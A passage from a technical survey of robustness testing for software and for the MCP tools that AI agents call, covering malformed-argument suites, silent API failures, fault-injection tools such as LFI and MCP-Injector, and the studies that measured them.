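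BikeWise, one of the public services, accepted a negative number as the maximum number of results and passed it to its database. The database rejected it, and the service sent the caller the full text of the failed query. In Docker, one field accepted only a 16-bit integer, but the interface description omitted this limit, so a programmer who followed the description carefully could still have sent a larger number and caused a server error.

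One of the university's own services used the number of items requested as the size of an array without checking it, so a very large number exhausted the available memory. Negative numbers exposed a different defect in the commercial database driver, which the service's developers had not written.

### Is a bad argument the caller's fault?

The QNX vendor's objection that the bug is in the caller is reasonable and applies to all these tests. Stopping the caller may even be the best response, because an Abort shows the programmer where the mistake is and prevents the program from continuing with bad data. Checks also take time, so many functions in the X Window library did not check their arguments and relied on the application to pass correct ones.

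The fuzz testers accepted part of this argument. In 1995 Miller and colleagues did not count a program as crashed if it had deliberately called the standard abort function. But they argued that a program should check all input from outside, because the check helps locate the fault. Without it, the component that received the bad value crashes, and its programmers may spend days looking for someone else's mistake.

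Laranjeiro and colleagues set a stricter standard for web services. They wrote that a client may make mistakes and send the wrong parameters, but the server must not crash or return an incorrect response. When the researchers reported server errors to the developers of the commercial telephone service, the developers confirmed that every one was a defect they needed to correct.

The caller may also be unable to avoid the mistake, as with Docker's undocumented limit. In other cases there is no mistake, as with the X applications that failed on legal clicks and keystrokes. Kropp and colleagues pointed out that software often ends up running in environments its designers did not plan for. They cited the loss of Ariane 5 flight 501. One root cause was navigation software reused from Ariane 4, which had robustness problems under the new rocket's flight conditions. Unlike a desktop program, a mission-critical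 system may not have the chance to restart after a failure.

The objection is most convincing for a library function that runs inside the calling program, because an Abort then stops only the program that made the mistake. It is much weaker for a service with many users, and it does not hold at all for the POSIX functions that crashed the whole machine, because one caller's mistake should not stop everyone else's work.

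### What the failures have in common

Simple values, like those in Ballista's pools, exposed most of these problems. In the REST tests, null values, empty values and odd strings were among the faults that exposed the most problems. In 2020, a single carriage return hung `bison`, a tool for building parsers.

Random input works less well when a program expects a strict format. When the Wisconsin group tested X Window applications, completely random messages rarely got past the format checks. As the group made more of each message valid, its tests reached deeper into the programs and found more bugs. Ballista mixes valid values with bad ones for the same reason.

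The causes were usually simple too. In 1995, pointer and array indexing errors were the most common. The utility `ctags`, for example, copied each line of input into a fixed-size buffer until the line ended, without checking whether the buffer was full, so a long enough line overwrote the memory after it. In 2020, Miller and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in another version of `ctags`. One loop lacked the check, although a similar loop a few lines below had it.

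The later study also found more programs that called a function without checking whether it had worked. In the university's four web services, the main cause was missing input validation. According to *Mutation Testing* (2016), a blog post by researchers who had worked on Ballista, robustness tests often find such bugs, where necessary code is missing.

Years of wide use had not removed these bugs, and several of the defects found in 2020 dated from 1994. Vendors could have known about some of the bugs. After their first study, Miller and colleagues published the tools, the exact test data and the file and line number of each bug they had identified, and people downloaded more than 2,000 copies. Five years later, about 40% of the reported bugs were still there in exactly the same form.

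Some software withstood the tests. In 1995 the group could not crash any of the network services it tried on three Unix systems, though informal tests several years earlier had crashed two. It also could not crash the X server, which controls the screen for all X applications. The researchers thought companies had paid more attention to these central components than to the small utilities, which carried little prestige. *Mutation Testing* reports the same pattern from the Ballista group's experience, where software was typically not robust until someone had tested its robustness.

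## Sending malformed arguments to the tools that agents call

Ballista needed an engineer to supply the data type of each parameter. A tool's schema already lists these types, so a test program can connect to an unfamiliar MCP server, choose a pool of values for each parameter and call the tools.

### From a schema to a test suite

Take the calendar tool `create_event` and add a fourth parameter, `calendar_id`, which identifies the calendar to write to. The schema requires all four parameters. A tester might choose these pools:

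| Parameter | Type | Pool size | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| `title` | string | 9 | "Auditors"; an empty string; a single space; 64 kilobytes of text; text with a line break; Arabic text; the number 7; null; omitted |
| `minutes` | integer | 10 | 60; 1; 0; −60; 2,147,483,648; 1.5; "60" as a string; "an hour"; null; omitted |
| `start` | string | 12 | a valid time next Tuesday; the same time with a time-zone offset; a date without a time; 30 February; a time of 25:00; a date two years ago; a date in the year 9999; "08/12/2026"; "Tuesday at three"; an empty string; null; omitted |
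| `calendar_id` | string | 8 | a calendar the user can edit; a read-only one; a deleted one; another user's; a well-formed identifier that never existed; the name "Work" instead of an identifier; null; omitted |

Trying every combination takes 9 × 10 × 12 × 8 = 8,640 calls. Covering every pair of values takes at least 120 (12 start times × 10 durations). The difference matters more here than for operating system functions, where thousands of tests could run in under a minute. At one request per second, a reasonable rate for someone else's server, the full set takes 2 hours and 24 minutes and the 120 calls take two minutes. Some calls will succeed and create real events, so the tester needs a spare account and a destructor that deletes them.

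Most of these calls never reach the calendar's own code if a validator checks the arguments against the schema first. Six of the titles, five of the durations, ten of the start times and six of the calendar identifiers have the right type. So 6 × 5 × 10 × 6 = 1,800 combinations satisfy the schema, and the validator should reject the other 6,840. The Coimbra researchers found the same problem with SOAP processors. To test the calendar itself, a tester should run a separate suite with only the values that satisfy the schema. Covering every pair of those values takes at least 60 calls.

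One advantage of the 6,840 invalid calls is that they come with an oracle. Ballista could not detect Silent failures because its data types were not specific to one function. A schema is specific to one tool, so the tester should investigate when a call violates it and the server reports success. Not every such case is a defect, since a server that converts the string "60" to the number 60 has probably done what the caller wanted.

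Tool calls also allow mistakes that C function calls do not. C matches arguments to parameters by position, and the compiler normally checks their number. A tool call matches them by name, so a caller can omit a field, add one that doesn't exist, or get a name slightly wrong. If `minutes` were optional with a default of 30, a call that set `duration` to 60 might create a half-hour meeting and report success. JSON Schema, the format that MCP uses for these descriptions, accepts undeclared fields unless the schema's author forbids them.

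Other bad values have the right name and type and are wrong only about the world:

- A value in the wrong unit, such as 3,600 for an hour because the caller was thinking in seconds.
- A stale identifier, such as that of a calendar the user deleted yesterday.
- A plausible record that never existed, such as event 4418 when the last real event is 4417.

Ballista used an early form of stale identifier, a file descriptor for a deleted file. A similar constructor can produce a stale identifier for a calendar tool by creating a calendar, saving its identifier and deleting the calendar before the test call. Stale identifiers deserve more attention in MCP than they did in C, because MCP servers depend on the model to carry identifiers between calls.

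### Which mistakes models make

A tester can invent bad values indefinitely, so it helps to know which ones models produce. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, read through the tool calls of an agent called ToolLLaMA and sorted its argument mistakes into five categories:

- Missing information, where the model leaves out something the task needs.
- Redundant information, where it adds a restriction the user did not ask for, such as a limit on the number of results.
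- Hallucinated names, where it uses a parameter that the tool doesn't have.
- Specification mismatch, where a value has the wrong type, format or range.
- Task deviation, where a value doesn't fit the user's request, such as the region "US" for a question about Australia.

They then took 600 successful runs from each of four models and repeated them with 15 changes to the tool's documentation, the user's request or the results of earlier calls. Hallucinated names never appeared in more than 4% of runs. Specification mismatches stayed below 8% except when the documentation gave the wrong data type, which raised them to between 20% and 24%. Deleting one detail from the user's request had the largest effect. It led to task deviations in 42% to 59% of runs, because the models tended to make up the missing value and call the tool anyway.

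These rates probably overstate the effect of each change. Xiong and colleagues counted a failure when the new arguments differed from those of the original run, and some of the differences may be ordinary variation. Even restyling the field names in a tool's results, which removes no information, produced task deviations in about 19% of runs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 20% for GPT-4o-mini. The models are also old. The ranking of the mistakes is more useful than the percentages, and it suggests that testers should spend less effort on strange data types and more on plausible values that the user never gave.

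Newer models make similar mistakes. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models ordinary tasks in plain English and ran the resulting calls on live commercial services. One service for finding people had a `department` parameter, described only as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'". The service accepted at least 18 terms, but the description listed only one. The models used reasonable words such as `engineering` and `information_security`, which the service did not recognise, and all 88 attempts returned no results. For two other parameters, whose descriptions listed more of the accepted terms, only 9 of 178 attempts failed in this way.

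Some models also filled in fields whose values they could not know. When Li and colleagues showed the models all twenty of the service's parameters, two models supplied a value for an unknowable one, such as the cursor that marks a position in a long list, in every call, while five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every field it could see, apparently as a wildcard, although the documentation didn't mention wildcards. The tasks needed three parameters, but the average call had 5.4. Some models also changed parameter names slightly, for example by dropping a pair of brackets at the end. Extra fields and slightly altered names therefore belong in the pools even for recent models.

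### What a schema can rule out

Schema-constrained generation can prevent many of these mistakes by restricting a model's output, token by token, to text that fits the schema. If it works as intended, the model can't send a string for an integer, leave out a required field or choose a value outside a fixed list. In the calendar example, it would make 6,840 of the 8,640 combinations impossible. The remaining 1,800 include calls with the date 30 February, the deleted calendar or the duration of minus 60 minutes. Of Xiong and colleagues' categories, it would remove hallucinated names and many specification mismatches but not task deviation, the most common category in most of their tests.

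The benefit also depends on how many constraints the schema's author wrote down. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of permitted values, and only 15.2% had any machine-checkable constraint beyond the basic type, such as a range or a format. About 40% of the descriptions had at least one constraint written only in prose, which a model may follow but a validator can't enforce.

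Moving the list of accepted departments into the schema reduced failures with the people-search service from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Across all the parameters tested this way, the models still chose a value outside the list in 3 of 395 calls.

Li and colleagues also sent 219 deliberately altered calls to services from 27 vendors. They excluded the calls where the service correctly interpreted the altered value. Among the rest, all 111 calls that broke a constraint a program could check produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a constraint stated only in prose failed silently. This contrast is less surprising given that the calls went through Monid, a commercial gateway that checks arguments before passing them on and that produced 110 of the 111 errors. The result mainly shows that a validator enforces the rules it can check and that the vendors behind it often don't enforce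 the rest. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company that runs Monid.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, measured how often agents still get wrong results with a strict schema in place. They asked agents to count records in nine public databases and gave them documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. Without protection, seven open models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. With strictly typed tool calls, the rate fell to 28.6%. Some of these databases take a whole search expression as a single string, and a schema can't check whether a filter inside that string is correct.

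A service can also accept a request that contains a value in the wrong format. iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, has a parameter for the latest date to include. Dip and colleagues changed the parameter's documentation to ask for the day first, as in 31/12/2020. The service ignored dates in that format, so its counts included later sightings. Agents gave a wrong count in 97.1% of runs. Rejecting unknown parameter names did not help, because the parameter's name was correct.

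### Rejections that a model can use

When a model calls a tool with a bad argument, the server should reject the call and help the model work out what to do next. The current version of the Model Context Protocol, released on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), still separates protocol errors, which the model may never receive, from tool execution errors, which the client should pass on to the model. A malformed request, meaning one that breaks the general structure of a `tools/call` request, is a protocol error. Servers must validate all tool inputs, and arguments that are invalid for a particular tool are execution errors, as are violations of business rules. A server that follows the standard should therefore answer every invalid call in the calendar suite with an execution error. It should also return an execution error for an expired identifier and mention the expiry, so that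 the model can create a new basket or session instead of retrying the old one.

A tester still has to read the error message, because a deliberate rejection and a bug can look alike. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors* guide to its TypeScript development kit explains that the kit catches any exception in a tool's code and turns it into an execution error. Suppose the calendar tool deliberately rejects a negative duration but fails on a missing title because its programmer forgot to check for one. Both failures reach the client with `isError` set to true, and the server keeps running, so a test that checks only for crashes and hangs records both as passes.

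In the guide's example of a useful message, a model requests a note called "drafts", which does not exist, and the server replies: `No note with id "drafts". Known ids: welcome`. The model can then choose an identifier that exists. The specification's example for a date in the past includes the rule and today's date, which a model might not otherwise know. A server with too many notes to list could name the tool that searches them.

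Real services often return much less helpful errors. In Li and colleagues' tests, all 113 rejections from the gateway named the faulty parameter and listed the permitted values, but all 14 rejections from the vendors themselves contained only the words "Invalid input: HTTP 400". A programmer who received that message could look for the mistake in the documentation, but an agent usually has only the message and the tool description that led to the mistake, so it has to guess what to change.

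### Automated testers and the bugs they find

Ballista's method tests a tool without an agent, so some of the failures it finds may depend on arguments that no agent would send. In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) tried to find only failures that a user's request could trigger. They had run American Fuzzy Lop, a well-known random-input tester, on an agent tool for several hours and found no realistic cases.

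ToolFuzz first tests the tool without an agent, looking for arguments that make it fail. For example, a map search tool rejected any query of 100 characters or more, but its documentation did not mention the limit. ToolFuzz found a long string of addresses that caused an error. It then had a language model write a natural request containing those addresses and gave the request to an agent. ToolFuzz recorded a failure only if the agent's own call caused an error in the tool.

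Milev and colleagues tested ToolFuzz on 32 tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and on 33 tools they had written for the purpose. ToolFuzz found 41 distinct errors with 3,297 requests. A simpler method, which gave a model each tool's name and documentation and asked for requests likely to break the tool, found 38 but needed 28,824 requests.

ToolFuzz also tests for wrong answers, which are much harder to recognise. It generates several requests that mean the same thing, such as "Find grocery store near San Jose" and "Find supermarket near SJ USA", and compares the outcomes. In the map example, only one of four such requests returned any shops. ToolFuzz reports a failure if the agent's arguments differ, the tool's results differ, and a language model rates the final answer implausible. Even with all three conditions, 534 of the 1,156 reported failures (46%) were false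 alarms. The search for tool errors had no false alarms, because error messages can be detected without interpretation.

One of the real failures involved PubMed, a database of medical papers. A user asked for cancer papers from 2020 that used RNA technology, and the agent searched for "cancer RNA technology 2020". The tool returned a paper from 2024. PubMed has a special syntax for dates, but LangChain's description of the tool left it out. After Milev and colleagues added the syntax to the description, the agent used it and found a paper from 2020.

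A model also rewrote tool descriptions using the failures that ToolFuzz had found. On a set of file-management tasks, this raised an agent's success rate from 22% to 33%. Rewriting the same descriptions without the failures raised it to between 30% and 32%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on them. The failures helped more with a terminal tool whose original description was poor. There, the success rate was 30% with the rewrite that used the failures and 25% with the best rewrite that didn't.

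*ToFu* (2026) applies similar ideas to MCP servers. It generates tests and oracles from each tool's description and combines them with checks based on a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. It covered 3,405 tools from 273 code repositories and found 253 verified bugs in 118 MCP servers. Many were security problems, such as a file tool that could reach files outside its permitted folder. An attacker would exploit such a bug deliberately, but an agent could also trigger it with a mistaken path. The bug count is therefore somewhat relevant to accidental faults, although it doesn't measure how often they happen.

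Human checking remains important when a language model judges the test results. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) used a language model as the judge in an audit of 63 tools from ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. Two of the researchers then repeated 198 test cases from 15 randomly chosen tools and looked up the relevant records on the services' own websites. The paper reports only outcomes that the researchers had verified. This precaution is sensible, but it gives up much of the speed of an automated audit.

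*Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) started from 407 closed bug reports about 107 MCP servers and found verified fixes for 221 of the reports. Many of the fixes concerned starting the server, running its tools, describing those tools to clients, or documentation. Tests that send arguments need a running server, so they can't find one that fails to start because its configuration is missing a setting. They also don't test whether the installation package includes all the necessary files.

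Taraghi and colleagues describe servers whose published schema doesn't match the code that handles calls. This is a problem for schema-driven testing because the schema supplies both the test values and part of the oracle. If the calendar's code expects `duration` but its schema lists `minutes`, every call that follows the schema will fail, and the tester will notice quickly as long as the suite includes some such calls. If the code accepts a parameter that the schema omits, tests based on the schema will never include it.

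### Mistakes that return success

The most important failures for agents may be those that produce no error. Dip and colleagues surveyed 15 public APIs, most of them scientific databases. They sent each API the same search with no filter, with the correct filter, and with two or three plausible but wrong filter names. For example, NCBI's gene database expects `human[orgn]` inside the search text, but a caller might try `organism=human`.

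Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one of the wrong names. They returned HTTP status 200, which means success, along with the count for the search without any filter:

| API | Count returned | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| arXiv | 186,698 | 2,799 | 67 |
| NCBI gene | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| Europe PMC | 291,095 | 15,436 | 19 |
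| Zenodo | 110,913 | 25,549 | 4 |
| GitHub search | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3 |
| DataCite | 609,191 | 216,660 | 3 |
| GBIF | 31,660 | 11,681 | 3 |
| iNaturalist | 18,185 | 11,212 | 2 |

The smaller errors may be more dangerous. Someone who knows the field might notice a count that is 691 times too large, but a count of 18,185 sightings looks ordinary even when the correct count is 11,212.

The other five APIs rejected the wrong names with an error. But one of them, ClinicalTrials.gov, returned a shorter page and reported success when Dip and colleagues requested more records per page than it allows, which brings the number of APIs that failed silently to 11 of 15. Five of the APIs that ignored wrong names also shortened pages. Three APIs silently dropped a correctly named filter if its value contained a typo, such as a bad year.

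The survey measured how services respond to wrong names that the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes. Fifteen APIs are also too few to estimate a rate for web services in general. But these services are well known and well documented, so there is little reason to think that obscure ones are stricter.

All of these cases are Silent failures on the CRASH scale. An oracle that checks only for crashes and hangs passes them, because the server kept running and promptly returned a well-formed reply. Looking for status codes in the 500s, as bBOXRT does for REST services, also finds nothing. MCP lets a tool declare the structure of its output, but checking replies against that structure doesn't help, because 2,921,148 and 4,225 are both valid integers.

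The tester can detect many Silent failures by making another call and comparing the results. If a search for human genes and a search for mouse genes return the same count, the service has probably ignored the species. Dip and colleagues tried this on 28 wrong filter names that services had ignored, and it exposed 26. Ballista's researchers needed many versions of Unix to estimate Silent failures, whereas this method compares a service only with itself. Dip and colleagues use the same idea in SilentGuard, their runtime defence for agents.

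Li and colleagues applied a similar comparison to the people-search service. These four calls differ only in two arguments, and all returned success:

| `seniority` | `employees_range` | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | omitted | 160,884 |

The service requires a comma between the lower and upper limits of a company-size range. With a hyphen instead, it returned the same count as with no range at all, so it had discarded the filter. A single call would not have revealed this, and 160,884 people at companies of the wrong size could easily have ended up in a report.

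These comparisons can mislead. Live databases change between calls, and one of Li and colleagues' counts fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 during testing. A filter may also make no difference because every matching record already satisfies it, which can easily happen when a search returns only a few. Of the 19 free-text parameters that Li and colleagues checked, nine appeared to have no effect, but only two had enough results to be convincing. Tools that change something need a different check, such as reading an event back after `create_event` returns success and comparing its length with the request.

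Even a careful comparison misses a wrong argument if it is valid and the service applies it correctly. Li and colleagues asked models to find certified pre-owned cars on a service whose description read "Vehicle condition: used or new". The service also accepted `cpo` for certified cars, but the description didn't mention it. In all 23 attempts, the models chose `used`. The service correctly returned 21 used cars, so only someone who knew what the user had asked for could tell that the search was wrong.

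## Injecting errors, delays and wrong values into tool results

A tester can also leave the tool unchanged and return a bad result to its caller. Engineers first tested conventional programs this way, usually by returning an error code. A program that opens a file or requests memory should handle a failure of that operation, but such failures are rare, so the code that handles them may not run until after the program is released.

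### Making a library call fail

*LFI* (Marinescu and Candea, 2009) describes an injector that works between an application and its shared libraries, which are collections of functions that many programs use. The injector tests the application by returning errors from the library, whereas Ballista passes bad arguments to a library.

LFI builds a substitute library with the same functions as the real one. Each substitute function counts its calls and checks a test plan, then either returns an error code or passes the call to the real function. The tester doesn't need the source code of the application or the library.

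An injected error should be one that the real function can return, but documentation often omits some of these errors. LFI therefore finds the possible error codes by analyzing the library's machine code. For the Linux function `modify_ldt()`, the manual listed three codes and LFI found a fourth. In a small library that Marinescu and Candea checked by hand, LFI found 52 of the 62 possible codes and reported no false ones.

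The researchers tried LFI on Pidgin, an instant messenger, with a 10% chance of failure on each input or output call. Pidgin crashed shortly after they entered their login details. The separate process that Pidgin used to look up network addresses did not check whether it had written each result completely. After an incomplete write, the main program read the wrong bytes as the length of an address, tried to allocate an enormous amount of memory and aborted. The fault and the crash were in different processes, but LFI had saved a script that repeated the injection, so the researchers could trace the cause in minutes.

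A later version let testers choose much more precisely which call should fail, such as the tenth call to a function or only calls from one part of the program. *An Extensible Technique for High-Precision Testing of Recovery Code*, by Marinescu, Banabic and Candea, describes using it to find 11 serious bugs in four established systems, including Git and the MySQL database. Some were in the recovery code itself. When a memory request failed in BIND, a widely used name server, the cleanup routine first checked whether certain data structures were ready. They weren't yet, so the check stopped the program.

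One MySQL bug shows how much the choice of call matters. It appeared when `close()` failed just after the program had released a lock. Marinescu and colleagues ran the same MySQL test 100 times under each of three plans:

| Calls to `close()` that fail | Runs that triggered the bug |
|---|---|
| 10% of all calls, at random | 16 |
| 10% of calls from the source file with the bug | 45 |
| Calls that closely follow the release of a lock | 100 |

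Random injection worked less well at higher probabilities, because an earlier failure diverted the program before it reached the bug. The most precise plan worked every time, but only someone who already knew about the bug could have written it. A tester who makes an agent's calls fail at random faces the same problem, since an error on the first call may end the task before the agent reaches the step the tester wants to test.

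Injection made the existing tests run about 35% more of the recovery code in Git and about 60% more in BIND, but total code coverage rose by less than one percentage point in each. Recovery code is such a small part of a large program that testing it barely changes total coverage.

### Mishandled errors in real outages

Faulty recovery code also causes many of the worst failures in practice. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five distributed data storage and processing systems. It classified 48 as catastrophic because all or most users lost their data or normal access to the system.

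In 92% of the catastrophic failures, a component correctly reported a non-fatal error, and the code that received the report handled it incorrectly. In all but one of these cases, the code checked for the error but responded in the wrong way. Only 25% of the other failures involved incorrect error handling.

Many of these mistakes were trivial. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only logged it. In another 8%, it shut down the whole cluster because it treated a minor error as a serious one. In 2%, programmers had marked the handler "TODO" and never finished it, and one of these unfinished handlers took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. A further 23% of the catastrophic failures came from less obvious mistakes that running the handler once in a test would have exposed. Simple tests of error handling could therefore have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures.

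These figures don't show how often error handling fails, because the study could not count the errors that programs handled correctly. They also depend on the definition of catastrophic. Of the 198 failures, 44 produced an incorrect result, but only one of those counted as catastrophic. The 92% figure doesn't apply to agents, because an incorrect result may well be the worst outcome for them.

Yuan and colleagues suggested starting from each error handler and constructing a test that reaches it, instead of injecting errors at random. This advice applies directly to an agent's harness, which is conventional code, but not to the language model, because nobody can read through a model to find its error handlers.

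### Chaos engineering

Netflix moved fault injection from the laboratory to its live service. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers can respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) named the wider practice and presented it as a form of experiment. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, predict that it will stay normal during a fault, inject the fault for some users and compare them with a control group. Netflix's main measure is the number of users who start a video each second, which rises and falls predictably over the day.

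*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that runs chaos experiments automatically. One example tests what happens when the bookmark service, which stores where a viewer stopped watching, fails. Viewers should still be able to start a video, though perhaps from the beginning. The platform assigns 1% of users to a control group and 1% to an experimental group, then makes every call to the bookmark service fail for the experimental group. If both groups start videos at the same rate, the fallback works.

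To limit the harm an experiment can do, the platform runs experiments only on weekdays between nine and five, stops them early if too many customers are affected, and limits all current experiments combined to 5% of the traffic in a region.

Netflix's fault injection system injects only errors and added delay. Many underlying problems look like one of these to the caller, since a bad software release often returns errors and an overloaded server responds slowly. The system doesn't inject wrong values, which would hardly affect Netflix's main measure, the number of videos started. For example, a wrong bookmark would start a film in the wrong place without changing that number. An agent, however, bases its next step on what a tool returns, so injectors for agents need to include wrong values as well.

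### How MCP-Injector changes a tool's reply

Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, the system used in the fault trials described earlier. It is a proxy program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers. It looks like a server to the agent and a client to each server, so neither side needs any changes.

Suppose the agent calls `list_events` to see whether Tuesday afternoon is free. MCP-Injector handles the call in four stages:

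1. It observes the tool name, the arguments and the context.
2. It decides whether to inject a fault and which one, using the fault profile, any fault already in progress and a seeded random stream.
3. It acts by forwarding the call, delaying it, changing the reply or answering in the server's place.
4. It records any injected fault in a log.

The fault comes from one of six operators, and a seventh, the null operator, does nothing. The table also gives each fault's share of the mix in Iannillo and colleagues' experiments.

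| Operator | Effect on the reply | Share of fault mix |
|---|---|---|
| Null | None | – |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words with random values of the same type | 13.7% |
| Invalid output | Changes the result to a type that violates the tool's schema | 4.0% |
| Explicit error | Replaces the result with an MCP error message | 71.2% |
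| Delayed response | Holds the result back for 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| Hang | Never answers | 8.2% |

The researchers set the strength of these faults by hand. They chose a 30-second delay because the connection times out after 60 seconds, so a much longer delay would have become a hang. They replaced well under 100% of the words because a fully scrambled reply would usually no longer parse as JSON, making the output invalid rather than incorrect.

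Random words are a fairly crude imitation of a wrong answer. If a third of the words in a calendar reply are random, an attentive reader will probably notice. A reply that omits a meeting looks normal, but MCP-Injector has no operator for missing results. Iannillo and colleagues list this among its limitations, along with the lack of operators for shortened replies and changes to a tool's schema.

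MCP-Injector can produce errors and hangs without contacting the server, so a `create_event` call that returns an injected error may not have created an event. Skipping the server leaves untested the case where the server creates the event but its reply is lost, and where a retry could book the meeting twice.

### How long a fault lasts

MCP-Injector sets a fault's persistence separately from its kind. A permanent fault affects every later call it applies to, while a transient fault affects only one call. An intermittent fault stays selected for a random number of calls, each of which has a small chance of failing.

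An agent should respond differently to the same error message depending on whether the injected error is transient or permanent. One retry gets past a transient error, but retrying never gets past a permanent one. The agent can't see which kind was injected, so it has to infer this from the message and from what happens when it retries.

The random seed reproduces the same faults only if the agent repeats its calls, since one extra call can shift every later random choice.

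The null operator, which injects no fault, checks whether the proxy itself lowers the agent's score, as it might by slowing the tools down or accidentally altering their replies. Iannillo and colleagues ran every task without the proxy, with the proxy and the null operator, and with the proxy and faults. They made 18 comparisons between the first two conditions and found no statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of tests, although one combination of model and agent software came close. The proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call, much less than the model usually took to respond.

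### Where the fault mix came from

Real tools don't produce all six faults in equal proportions, so Iannillo and colleagues based their weights on problems that people had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss defects. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers. They took up to 200 recent issue reports and pull requests (proposed code changes) from each repository, along with the discussion. After filtering, they had 57,240 threads.

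GPT-4o then classified each thread by the kind of failure and its persistence. About three quarters of the threads (42,411) did not describe a failure. Of the other 14,829, the researchers dropped 1,005 because the kind of failure or its persistence was unclear, which left 13,824. As a check, two researchers independently classified a sample of 117 threads and reported high agreement, though it was higher for the kind of failure than for persistence.

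Each combination's weight is its share of the 13,824 failures. For example, 9,075 threads described a permanent explicit error, which gives that combination a weight of 65.6%. Explicit errors of all durations make up 71.2% of the mix, the three faults that return altered content 19.1%, and delays and hangs 9.7%. Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the mix, intermittent faults 8.0%, and transient faults less than 1%.

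Iannillo and colleagues call the 19.1% silent, but that figure includes the 4.0% with the wrong type. If the tool has declared the structure of its output, a client could detect these type errors by checking replies against that structure.

The reported share of permanent faults is almost certainly higher than the true share for tools in everyday use. A person who meets a brief outage usually tries again and forgets about it. A tool that fails every time is worth reporting, and a developer can reproduce the problem and confirm it. For example, a group of tools might have 1,000 brief outages and 100 permanent defects in a year. If users report 1% of the outages and 90% of the defects, the issue tracker will contain 10 outages and 90 defects. Permanent faults will then make up 90% of the reports but only about 9% of all faults.

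The researchers acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile. They also compare it with a study of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions, in which 61.4% were bugs that appear reliably under the same conditions. That is also a majority, but 30 points lower, so it gives only loose support. Issue reports probably understate silent faults as well, because people can't report wrong values they haven't noticed.

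### What the injector actually delivered

The experiments were harsher than the percentages in the mix suggest, because those percentages describe the faults MCP-Injector selects rather than how many calls they affect. It made its first selection at the first tool call of a run, and if it selected a permanent fault, that fault applied to every tool for the rest of the run. In about two thirds of selections, therefore, every call returned an error, and neither a retry nor a different tool could help. An outage of a whole server can look like this, but a bug report may concern only one of the server's tools.

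Intermittent faults had the opposite problem and often never fired. The researchers had derived their activation rates for a schedule that switches between working and faulty periods, but the injector used the rates differently. Once it selected an intermittent explicit error, each call had only a 2.2% chance of failing, and the injector made a new selection after about four calls on average. Most such selections therefore ended without a fault. Of the 55 runs with no fault, 26 had drawn an intermittent fault that never fired, and in the other 29 the agent had made no tool call.

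The agents' behaviour changed the mix of faults further. Permanent incorrect output had a weight of 12.5% but made up 28.9% of the injected faults, because agents kept making calls when earlier ones appeared to succeed. Only nine of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent, so the experiments can show what agents do when their tools stay broken but provide almost no evidence about brief interruptions.

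### Choosing the call and the tools

Other injectors make different choices about which call should fail and what lies behind the tool.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gives each tool call a set probability of random failure, such as 20%, and chooses from eight types of fault, including timeouts, rate limits, outdated data and empty replies. The tools simulate services for tasks such as booking flights and scheduling meetings. Each service keeps its data in a simple record in memory, so the outcome is easy to check. After a flight booking, a program looks up the reservation and checks whether its status is "confirmed" and the passenger is the right one.

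Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, argue that simulated tools are too artificial for studying recovery. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, gives the agent real files and SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. It denies access to a file by changing the file's permissions, so the operating system refuses to open it whichever tool the agent uses. An agent that fails to open the file with `file_read` and tries `cat` instead gets the same refusal. If the fault were injected into `file_read` alone, `cat` would still work.

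The real components can produce only three of RetryRealistic's nine fault types. For the other six, the injector returns what the component would have returned, such as SQLite's message "database is locked". These messages are no more real than those in a careful simulation, although the data behind them is real.

RetryRealistic also injects each fault into a particular call. Each task specifies a tool and, if necessary, part of an argument, and the fault occurs on the first matching call. Each retry has a 50% chance of clearing a timeout, network error or locked database, so an agent that retries up to three times has an 87.5% chance of getting past the fault. The other six fault types persist, but each of the 30 tasks has another route to the correct answer, so a failed run is more informative than one in which every tool is broken.

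A fault aimed at a specific tool call may never fire, or may fire without changing the result. In 118 of 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that Kaynar and colleagues had targeted. Their partial-result fault, which returns only some of the data, fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, in some cases because the original result had only one row.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) first runs the agent normally and saves every tool reply, then runs it again with the saved replies, changing exactly one. Because everything the agent receives before the changed reply stays the same, a tester can see what the change did. The tester can then add a protective measure, such as an automatic retry, and run the agent against the identical fault to check whether it helps.

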